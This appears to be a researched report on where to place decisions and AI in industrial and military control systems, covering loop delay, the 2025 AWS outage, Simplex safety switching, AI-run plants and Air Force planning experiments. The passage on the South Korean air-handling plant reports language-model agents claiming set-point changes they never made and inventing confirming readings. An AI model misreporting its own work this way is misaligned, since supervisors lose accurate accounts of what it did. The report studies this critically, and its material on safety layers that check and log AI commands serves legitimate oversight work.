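The cost of delay is easiest to calculate in a plant. Every control loop has a crossover frequency, which is roughly the speed of the fastest fluctuation that it can still correct effectively. Its phase margin is the extra lag it can tolerate at that frequency, measured in degrees of a cycle, before its corrections start to make the error worse. A margin of 45 degrees is common. A fixed delay uses up some of it:

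phase lost in degrees = crossover frequency × delay × 57.3.

At a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second, one cycle takes about 6.3 seconds. Half a second is about a twelfth of that, or 29 degrees of phase.

| Crossover frequency (radians per second) | Added delay | Phase lost | Left from a 45-degree margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 seconds | 29° | 16° |
| 1 | 1 second | 57° | None: the loop is unstable |
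| 0.01 | 1 second | 0.6° | 44° |
| 0.01 | 30 seconds | 17° | 28° |

With half a second of delay, the faster loop still works, but it overshoots and takes longer to settle. Beyond about 0.79 seconds, each correction arrives so late that the swings grow. A loop a hundred times slower can tolerate a delay a hundred times longer.

These figures assume a constant delay, a roughly linear process and unchanged controller settings. An engineer can often restore stability by slowing the loop down, but the process will then stray further from its set point after each disturbance. The calculation also applies only if the measurement or the correction passes through the centre. If the centre changes the set point once an hour and a local controller makes the corrections, a second of network delay hardly matters. The centre can therefore supervise a loop even when delay prevents it from running that loop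 directly.

### Perrow on complexity and tight coupling

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. In a system with complex interactions, small failures can combine in ways that its designers and operators didn't foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one has this property, while an assembly line mostly doesn't. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so failures spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident its safeguards can't prevent. Such accidents are rare, but he called them normal because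 they come from the system's structure.

At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted, and operators could have handled any of them easily by itself. The *Book Review* that a university course prepared on Perrow's 1984 book describes one of them. A light on the control panel showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open, and it released coolant for 140 minutes. A central screen that presents commands as if they were results could mislead every site in the same way.

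Perrow saw a dilemma in organising such systems. Tight coupling requires central decisions, because events move quickly and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But when interactions are complex, the operators close to the equipment need to decide, because only they can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to do both at once, and found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation. A unified control layer can make interactions more complex by connecting equipment that used to be separate, and can tighten coupling by removing the pauses between steps.

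In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that these properties raise risk but reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They object that the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, which also adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Designers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting how controllers hand aircraft between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time.

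Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, also recommends building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. He also says that Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because managers had not made every effort to run those plants safely. His theory sets no numerical limit on coupling, so it cannot prove that a particular layer is unsafe. A buyer can still use it to ask the vendor what happens at site B when the data from site A are wrong.

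### Ten sites and one shared failure

Availability figures can make a central layer look safer than it is. Suppose ten sites depend on a layer that works 99.9% of the time. The layer is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and all ten sites stop together. If each site instead has its own controller that works only 99% of the time, each is down for about 88 hours a year, but if their failures are independent, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is one in 10²⁰.

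| | One layer at 99.9% | Ten separate controllers at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Hours down per site each year | 8.8 | 88 |
| Total site-hours lost each year | 88 | 876 |
| Hours with at least one site down | 8.8 | About 838 |
| Hours with three or more sites down | 8.8 | About 1 |
| Hours with all ten down | 8.8 | Effectively none |

Which is better depends on how the harm adds up. If ten factories make unrelated products, the owner mostly cares about total hours lost, and the central layer loses a tenth as many. If ten radar stations cover one border and the defence can manage without any two of them, separate controllers leave a dangerous gap for about one hour a year, compared with almost nine hours for the central layer.

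The separate controllers keep this advantage only while they fail independently. Ten controllers that run the same software and install the same faulty update on the same night can all fail together. The central layer's disadvantage also shrinks if each site can keep operating without it, because an outage then stops only the coordination between sites.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A shared layer failed in this way at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a fault in ordinary automation that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services in Northern Virginia depend. One program, the Planner, wrote a single plan for the region, listing which machines should receive traffic. AWS preferred one plan because it made capacity easier to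 manage. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently so that the work could continue if one copy failed.

Late on 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, that check was out of date. It overwrote a newer plan that a faster Enactor had just installed. The faster Enactor then ran its routine clean-up, found the old plan and deleted it, which removed every address for the database's main regional entry point. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to correct it by hand. The redundant copies protected AWS against the loss of an Enactor, but they also allowed two working Enactors to interfere with each other.

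The database errors lasted just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, so many leases lapsed during the outage. When the database returned, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited incoming work and restarted machines selectively. Later, new machines came into service before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment then failed automated health checks, and the system removed it from use until engineers switched off automatic failover.

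The effects also reached beyond the region. Some customers elsewhere could not run database queries because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a system that supplied account data returned invalid responses. The outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

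Rented machines that were already running stayed healthy, however, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use those copies. Services that needed a fresh response from the centre before they could act were hit hardest. A single incident cannot establish how often such failures happen, but it does show why a component's availability is a poor guide to the whole system's. The database's own outage would have fitted within the 8.8 hours a year that a 99.9% target allows.

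### Mission command and Future Combat Systems

Armed forces have long used mission command to deal with the problem of decisions made far from the action. The Department of Defense's dictionary defines it as conducting operations through decentralised execution based on mission-type orders. Such an order states the commander's intent and lets the unit decide how to achieve it. Suppose a company is ordered to secure a bridge so that a supply column can cross by dawn, but finds the bridge destroyed. If its commander knows the purpose, the company can secure a ford upstream without waiting for new orders. If the order was only to occupy the bridge, the company may stay there all night without securing another crossing.

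Mission command is a professional judgement drawn from experience, not proof that decentralised forces win. A higher headquarters still assigns boundaries, routes and scarce support, because otherwise two companies could independently choose the same ford and block each other. US Army doctrine makes mission command depend on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. An army builds these among people through years of training, so the doctrine doesn't support giving an AI agent the same latitude as a company commander.

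A common operating picture helps mission command when a company commander uses it to find neighbouring units, but harms it when a general uses it to direct the company from a distance. The same software allows both, so the organisation has to set rules for when a senior officer may intervene and practise them in exercises.

The US Army has tried to build a force around one network. Its Future Combat Systems programme, which began development in 2003, was to link new armoured vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors. The vehicles were to be lighter than the tanks they replaced, partly because designers expected crews with better information to need less armour. In April 2009 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, announced that he would cancel the vehicles, saying this approach did not reflect the lessons of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army ended the programme that year and moved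 some of its technologies into other projects.

Gates objected mainly to the vehicles and the contract, so the cancellation doesn't show that a single network is impossible. It does show how a design can make a unit depend on a useful network for its safety. Losing the data link leaves the crew of a heavily armoured vehicle less well informed, but it also endangers the crew if the vehicle is lightly armoured and relies on the link for protection. A buyer can check for the same risk in a plant by asking whether anyone plans to remove local instruments, spare capacity or experienced staff because the new layer will make them unnecessary.

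### Three designs and the tasks they suit

Most proposals fit one of three designs, or combine them.

| Design | Who decides | Tasks it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One headquarters or control room | Slower decisions about shared resources, such as tanker aircraft, power lines and spare parts | One fault or bad plan affects every unit |
| Federated with common rules | Each unit in its own area, using agreed data formats, boundaries and handovers | Work that meets at a few known points, such as air traffic sectors, allied forces and linked plants | Partners are slow to agree new rules, and problems collect at the boundaries |
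| Local with central advice | The person or controller on the spot, with forecasts and recommendations from the centre | Fast or unpredictable work, such as holding a temperature, defending a ship or rerouting a convoy | Units may ignore good advice or compete for the same resource |

A water company with ten pumping stations could combine central decisions, common rules and local control. Its control room might decide a day ahead which stations will pump when electricity is cheap, because the stations share one budget and the decision can wait. Common rules might limit how far each station may draw down a reservoir that its neighbours also use. Each station's own controller would keep the water pressure steady, since pressure can change faster than the control room can respond. If the control room went offline, the stations would probably pay more for electricity that day, but customers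 would still have water.

Central decisions are most attractive when units compete for the same resource, the centre receives the relevant facts, and the decision can tolerate communication delays. If the centre lacks those facts, faster software won't help. When the evidence is unclear, starting with local decisions and central advice is probably safer, because an organisation can centralise a decision later, but operators who stop making it gradually lose the skill to take it back.

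### Unified permissions with local decisions

All AI agents can share one set of permissions while decisions are still made locally, if the centre can state in advance what each agent may do. For example, it might allow an agent at a pumping station to vary a pump's speed between 40% and 80%, and forbid it to touch the chlorine supply. The agent or the local operator then chooses the speed without asking anyone.

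This arrangement needs local equipment that can check permissions while the link to the centre is down. The site must also keep its own log to send later, and local staff need a way to stop the agent themselves. Otherwise the permission system becomes a shared point of failure, which local decisions were supposed to avoid. AWS had a similar problem in October 2025, when some machines in its data-warehouse service could not renew their expired credentials. Automation responded by trying to replace the machines but could not launch new ones, so the affected warehouses became unavailable, some of them until the following day.

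If a permission lasts 24 hours, a site can work for a day without the centre, but an agent whose permission the centre has withdrawn could also continue at a disconnected site for up to a day. A lifetime of five minutes reduces that period to five minutes at most, but it also stops the site's other agents soon after the link fails. A long lifetime is reasonable for an agent that only reads temperatures. A short one is reasonable for an agent that can open a valve, provided the process can run safely without the agent.

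Some permissions depend on the particular case, such as whether to fire on a specific vehicle, so the centre cannot settle them in advance. If the centre has to approve every shot or valve movement, it is making each decision, and the unit can act no faster than its link to the centre allows.

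## Placing AI in an industrial control system

Control room staff could not approve every valve movement in a plant, so an owner who wants AI to act there has to decide which equipment it may influence and by what route. The main official advice is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025.

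### AI at each Purdue level

The agencies describe uses of AI at successive levels of a control system, starting with the equipment. Field devices at level 0 supply data for training models. At level 1, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. In a tank that has to stay at 80 °C, such a model might detect that the steam valve opens a little further each week, perhaps because scale is forming on the heating coil. At level 2, models monitor a whole production line for early signs of trouble and alert the operator. At level 3, models can use stored readings to forecast when a pump will need maintenance, and AI may also recommend actions to operators.

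Language models and AI agents mostly work at levels 4 and 5, on business processes such as ordering spare parts. Other models at these levels compare office and plant data to detect signs of an attack.

This division makes sense because a small predictive model makes one kind of prediction about one machine, and engineers can test it against years of past readings. People can ask a language model almost anything, which is useful in an office but makes its answers much harder to test.

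### Safety decisions and failsafes

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. The agencies' main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that a language model can produce a plausible but false answer that an operator may act on. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same alarm may get a different answer on another day. Engineers and auditors can't easily trace how a model reached its answer, and AI may be too slow for a control loop or fail to meet the safety standards for critical equipment.

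The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety. Their judgement therefore applies to whether to cut the steam at 95 °C, but not to which week to service the pump. They give no failure rates, so their judgement is based on the general properties of language models rather than on plant trials. It is still convincing for emergency shut-offs, because a sensor and a relay already do that job quickly and predictably, and a language model would mostly add new ways to fail. Changing a set point during a disturbance is a harder case, because the change could prevent an emergency or cause one.

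The agencies advise owners to limit what AI controls without a human in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it acts on the process directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies suggest that a threshold or a separate sensor should trigger human intervention. Owners should also list every AI component and everything that relies on it. They should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and include the steps for bypassing it in their incident plans. Those plans depend on staff still being able to run the plant by hand, a skill that the agencies warn may fade.

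Before adopting AI, an owner should check whether an established technology would do the job. Some equipment now arrives with AI built in, and the agencies want contracts that require vendors to disclose such features and let the operator disable them. They also tell owners to ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. NSA (2025), whose AI security centre is one of the nine bodies, summarises the advice as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

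### Advice, set points and direct control

AI can advise an operator, change set points, or directly control actuators such as valves. The automation company Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes these options by what the AI produces.

| Connection | What happens in the tank | If the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI suggests 82 °C, and an operator decides whether to enter it | The operator works without the suggestion |
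| Set points | The AI enters 82 °C itself, and software rejects anything outside 78–84 °C | The local controller holds the last accepted value |
| Direct control | The AI opens the steam valve to 43% | Another controller has to take over the valve |

Advice from the AI is the easiest to introduce, but someone has to read it and act on it. Set-point control removes that work and still tolerates some network delay, but its safety depends on the bounds. A range of 78–84 °C excludes absurd values, but the AI could still swing the tank's set point from one end of the range to the other every minute and wear out the valve. Engineers therefore also need to limit the size of each change and the total change over an hour, and set a minimum time between changes.

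Direct control is worth considering mainly where conventional controllers can't do the job. The AI becomes part of the control loop, so it must respond on time in every cycle, and a simpler system must be ready to replace it at any moment.

### The Simplex design

Simplex is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, the design combines a high-performance controller, which may be complex and adaptive, with a simpler one that engineers can guarantee to be safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out a common way to build the switch:

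1. Engineers define the admissible states, which are those that respect every safety and operating limit.
2. They work out which of these states are recoverable, meaning that the simple controller can keep the process within limits from then on.
3. They shrink the recoverable region by the distance that the process could travel before the next check.
4. In every cycle, the decision module checks the process. The complex controller stays in charge inside the smaller region, and the simple controller takes over outside it.

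Suppose an AI operates the inlet valve of a tank, and a safety instrumented system will shut down the plant if the liquid in the tank rises above 3 metres. The tank's base is 2 square metres and its pump delivers at most 20 litres a second, so the level rises by at most 1 centimetre a second, even with the outlet closed. The decision module checks the level every 5 seconds. The simple controller can only close the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds.

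If the full flow continued until the valve had closed, the level would rise another 20 centimetres, so the highest recoverable level is 2.80 metres. The level could also rise 5 centimetres between checks. The decision module therefore has to switch when the level passes

limit − maximum rise per second × (time between checks + time to close) = 3.00 − 0.01 × (5 + 20) = 2.75 metres.

Suppose the level is 2.74 metres, so the AI keeps control, and it then opens the inlet fully by mistake. At the next check the level is at most 2.79 metres, the simple controller takes over, and the level peaks at no more than 2.99 metres. As long as the figures for the pump, valve and sensor are right, no command from the AI to this valve can cause a shutdown. If the sensor might read 3 centimetres low, the switching level must be lowered to 2.72 metres.

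Switching cautiously leaves some of the tank's capacity unused. A valve that closes steadily lets through only about half the full flow on average as it closes, so a less cautious engineer could switch at 2.85 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) argues that the practical value of Simplex depends on how conservative the safe region is, and proposes calculating the region for current conditions while the system runs. On a day when the pump could deliver only 10 litres a second, for example, the original formula would allow switching at 2.875 metres.

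Placing the decision module far from the tank also reduces usable capacity. If the module were in a remote control centre and its order took 30 seconds to arrive, it would have to switch at 2.45 metres. The module and the simple controller therefore belong next to the tank, even if the AI runs elsewhere.

The guarantee also requires the safety controller and the logic that switches control to it to run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original design protects a plant only from faults in the complex controller, which here is the AI. If all three share an operating system, a crash in that system could disable the protection along with the AI. A buyer should ask whether they run on the same computer.

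Finally, the process needs a simple action that is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an automatic system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, whose backup is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Where engineers cannot verify a backup controller in advance, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks made while the system runs can replace that verification. A simple, safe action is harder to find for a large chemical plant, because shutting it down and restarting it are both hazardous.

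### Data-centre cooling at Google

Google moved from AI advice to automatic AI control of cooling in its data centres within two years. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory version. Neural networks recommended ways to save energy, and other networks predicted temperature and pressure an hour ahead to keep the recommendations within operating limits. Google reported that, in tests on a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and overhead, the energy used beyond computing, by 15%. The published graph covers a typical day on which staff turned the recommendations on and off. This is a fairly good comparison because the building stayed the same, but one day cannot show how well the system works across seasons.

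The operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that acted by itself. Every five minutes, software in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, discarded low-confidence actions, and chose those that would use the least energy within limits set by the operators. The local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Staff could leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules would take over smoothly.

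When automatic control began, efficiency was 12% better than in the past, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Gamble and Gao credit the growing amount of training data, but comparing with past performance does not rule out other causes, such as new equipment or changes in how staff ran the buildings. Google had confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions for safety and accepted smaller savings. The 40% figure for advice and the 30% figure for automatic control are based on different measures, so they do not show that advice saved more. Google had reason to advertise the savings because it developed the system, but it also paid for the electricity and so had reason to measure them properly.

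### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running example here is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi that belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The plant separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Conventional controllers ran most of the process, but at one distillation column operators still adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies gave this job to a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error what actions earn the highest score.

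Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura's 2026 account of how the company introduced the program. It was trained on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers examined its behaviour and retrained it if they could not explain an action or see a clear energy benefit. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the program controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control.

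From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the program ran the column for 35 days without anyone taking manual control, and every product met its specification. The trial continued for almost a year, through temperature differences of about 40 °C and modifications to the plant, before ENEOS adopted the program for regular use. According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years without any problem related to the model.

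Yokogawa, which supplied the program, claims a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). A footnote limits the comparison to the steam formerly used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must be much smaller. The figure also doesn't compare the program with another automatic controller, although the companies say conventional methods could not handle this task.

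Sakura's account is more useful than the vendor's because he is a customer, but he gave it at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The controller's four years of service are the best evidence that it is reliable, since a manufacturer would be unlikely to leave an unreliable controller on a continuous process for that long when its operators can switch it off.

### Several AI agents at a gas plant

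Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were controlling equipment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run the core process of a unit that removes acid gases with an amine solvent. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. The companies extended AI control to more sections of the unit in three phases.

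*Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that initial results were 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity and much less manual intervention. The companies were still evaluating the system in detail, so these figures are weaker evidence than the four years at Yokkaichi. Fadhili is still closer to what a site-wide proposal would require, because its agents have to work together, though only within one unit of the plant.

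### Language-model agents in simulated plants

The programs at Yokkaichi and Fadhili each learned to run a particular process. Researchers have begun to test whether a general-purpose language model can supervise a process without such training. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tests this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used in control research. Alhazmi works for the chemical company SABIC.

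The model could change set points within limits, switch on protective functions engineers had already designed, run approved procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown. It could not move a valve directly. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits, and also checked changes to set points and the use of protective functions against a forward simulation. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. A run succeeded if the plant stayed within its hard limits for 48 simulated hours without shutting down.

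| What supervised the basic controllers | Successful runs out of 39 | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | None |
| Conventional advanced control | 39 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

The difference between 24 and 39 overstates what a language model adds. The basic controllers ran with two protective functions switched off, and switching them on was enough to keep the plant within its limits in the dangerous scenarios. A fixed table of rules with the same information and powers as the language model also did this. The language model was much better at diagnosis. Sonnet 5 at high effort identified the right fault at least once in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rule table did so in two. Better diagnosis would help a team that has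 to repair the plant, but an owner who only wants to avoid shutdowns could use the rules.

The models also made changes in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no correction. This was usually harmless, but in one run GLM-5.2 reacted to a disturbance that the basic controllers could handle, and its series of changes drained a vessel until the plant shut down. Every change had passed the software's checks, which missed the cumulative effect because they tested one action at a time in a simulation that did not include the real disturbance. The other two shutdowns in the 156 supervised runs followed wrong diagnoses.

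When Alhazmi removed the checks, Sonnet 5 at high effort still succeeded in all 39 runs. This suggests that it made good decisions in these scenarios, but a model with a true failure rate of several per cent could also succeed 39 times in a row. Its performance also depended on the information it received. In all three runs of one scenario, it ignored an order to change the product's composition. It stopped ignoring the order once Alhazmi made the software report the gap between the target and the actual product. The study did not compare the model with human operators.

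Alhazmi argues that the results contradict the view that language models are too unpredictable to supervise a safety-critical process. The results weaken the case for a blanket ban on language models above the control loops. They contradict the nine agencies' judgement about safety decisions less directly, because the model worked below an independent safety system that could still shut down the plant.

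Language models can also write the programs that local controllers run, so their mistakes can reach level 1 even if the models never connect to the plant. The benchmark *PLCWorld* (2026) runs such programs in simulated plants. GPT-5.5's programs succeeded in about 84% of easy and medium tasks but only 24.5% of hard ones. On hard tasks that involved moving materials, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of 22% and a safety-violation rate of 55%, compared with 4% and 53% for Claude Sonnet 5. A buyer who compared only success rates would prefer Gemini without learning how often its programs were unsafe. Adding automatic verification to the workflow did not consistently improve results.

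Results are better for planning known production steps. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that, in a test of 50 requests in ordinary language, 88% of the sequences agents planned ran successfully on a modular production system. That is promising for a prototype, but a factory would still have to catch the other 12% before they wasted material or damaged equipment.

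Several research groups use separate software to check a language model's proposals. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a planner whose every proposal must pass an external check before equipment moves. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a safety fallback for when the agents find no acceptable plan.

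### Language-model agents on a real plant

Physical experiments are rarer, and their tasks are usually easier than those in industry. The experiments in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) used small laboratory systems that changed slowly within a narrow range, and they relied on commercial cloud models.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents on larger equipment, an air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant is made of commercial industrial machines, and several research groups use it daily. In each run, an agent had to bring the humidity or temperature into a target band by changing one permitted set point. Joo and Kim did not tell the agent which set point it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn both from refusals.

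Every command went through a separate safety layer. This software checked whether the run allowed that set point, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. It then wrote the value to the controller, read it back and logged it.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. All eight humidity runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. Both tasks were slow enough for a language model to work out its next step, so the results provide little evidence about faster processes.

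The safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of these tried to change a set point that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Because the agents had to discover the limits, the refusal rate does not measure how often they issued dangerous commands. However, 11 of the refused commands tried to change the chilled-water set point, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. A well-informed agent may therefore request more access than one that knows less about the plant.

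In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported set-point changes it had never made. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours, yet reported five changes and gave confirming readings for four of them. When it saw that the set point had not moved, it attributed the difference to the plant. A supervisor who relied on its messages would have had a detailed but false account of the afternoon's work. The safety layer's log was accurate because the agent did not write it, which strongly supports keeping logs in the shared control layer, outside the agents.

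Joo and Kim also tested what the agents need to know, using nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. They added about 45,000 characters of organised text about the plant to the agents' instructions. The agents then avoided the most tempting mistake about 80% of the time, up from about 60%, although the text largely stated the answers to some tasks. A model with 9 billion parameters, small enough for a plant's own computers, scored higher with this text than a model with about 750 billion parameters did without it.

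The agents rarely looked up past lessons. When they needed a search tool to read the operating journal, they searched in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. The journal and documents for this one plant run to about 1.5 million characters, so a site with fifty such plants could not fit everything into an agent's instructions. Someone has to select and maintain what an agent reads, because an agent connected to all of a site's data may not use the right part.

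### From one process to a whole site

Each successful deployment had a limited process, an objective engineers could measure, and hard bounds on the AI. A whole site has many processes that share steam, power and materials, so results from one column are a poor guide to how fifty AI controllers would interact. Repeating the work is also slow. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months to reach the end of its first trial, which covered a single column with two valves.

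Objectives are harder to define clearly for a whole site than for a single unit. Engineers could tell the program at Yokkaichi to hold a level, meet a specification and save steam. A site manager also has to weigh output against maintenance, emissions and delivery dates, and the right balance may change within a week. AI can help each unit meet its target, but people still have to set targets that do not conflict.

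Hard bounds carry over best, because software can enforce them on every unit, but bounds that are safe for each unit alone may not be safe when units are connected. Suppose two of the 3-metre tanks stand in a row, each with its own Simplex design. The engineers of the upstream tank assumed that at least 10 litres a second would always flow on to the next tank, so the level would rise by at most half a centimetre a second, and they set the switching level at 2.875 metres. When the downstream tank gets too full, its simple controller closes its inlet, which is also the upstream tank's outlet. The upstream level can now rise by 1 centimetre a second. In the 25 seconds its protection needs, it could rise from 2.875 to 3.125 metres, and the safety system would shut down the plant even though both simple controllers worked as designed.

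Engineers could avoid this by assuming that the outlet may close at any time, which wastes capacity, or by analysing the two tanks together. Joint analysis is manageable for two tanks but much harder for hundreds of connected units. For a whole site or network, the evidence therefore supports using AI to advise on slow, shared decisions, and perhaps letting it change set-points within joint limits that engineers have checked. Until engineers have tested how the units affect one another, AI should directly control only single units that have their own local backup.

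## Checking the plans that AI produces

When AI only advises, its value depends on the quality of its plans. Engineers can judge an AI that runs a distillation column by the cost of the steam the column uses, but commanders cannot test a battle plan in combat beforehand. Armed forces therefore have experienced staff assess such plans, test them in simulations, and examine how the software produced them.

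### From a commander's aim to a ranked list

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge before an enemy column crosses it at dawn, without harming a nearby village. Planning software typically turns such an aim into courses of action in four stages:

1. It sets constraints. For example, the strike must happen before 05:30, no weapon's blast may reach the village, and every aircraft needs enough fuel to return.
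2. It generates options. Eight aircraft, five weapons, six routes and four take-off times give 960 combinations, and the software discards those that break a constraint.
3. It scores the options that remain.
4. It ranks them and shows the commander the best few.

The scoring rule can decide the outcome. Suppose the score is

chance of success − *w* × chance of losing the aircraft,

where *w* reflects how much the commander wants to avoid a loss. A direct route has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of losing the aircraft, while a longer route has chances of 75% and 2%. If *w* is 1, the direct route wins by 0.80 to 0.73. If *w* is 3, the longer route wins by 0.69 to 0.60. A commander who writes "accept moderate risk" has not chosen between these values, so a staff officer, a programmer or a language model has to choose one.

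Conventional optimisers are well suited to searching, scoring and ranking. They can compare millions of combinations, and a correctly written one never breaks a constraint it has been given. But they need every fact and preference as a number or a rule, and they don't account for constraints that nobody entered. Language models can turn a written order into constraints and weights for the optimiser, and explain its ranking in ordinary words. They can also write whole plans, but they may ignore constraints in their instructions, so separate software has to check each plan.

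*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to plan operations with language models. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building the software, which is meant to draft operational plans and orders and then war-game the options automatically.

### The first two DASH experiments

The US Air Force tests planning tools in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build prototypes alongside battle managers, who try them in simulated operations. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each DASH experiment in 2025 covered one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). DASH 1, in April, covered deciding which actions, such as attacking or resupplying, are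 possible, permissible and desirable in a given case.

DASH 2, in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this unaided, then built tools and tested them in 45-minute simulations. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, estimated that one fix to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%, though this figure did not come from running the corrected software. He also said that the tools' error rates were similar to people's.

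The published figures for speed and quantity conflict. Ohlund said that the tools were sixteen times faster than people and produced thirty times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, said that software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster. He also said that the software produced ten options and people produced three. The 6,000 solutions come to about 300 per problem. These officials were probably counting different things. The tools were clearly much faster, but the figures do not establish by how much.

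Claude also said that some of the machines' options were not viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, in which the software matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud, which can block the weapon's sensor. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. A captain who took part told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

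The tools also suggested options that people might have missed. One sergeant said he automatically thinks of aircraft when he needs a sensor, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Software that searches every service's equipment could help him even if he has to reject some of its suggestions.

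### What 6,000 options contain

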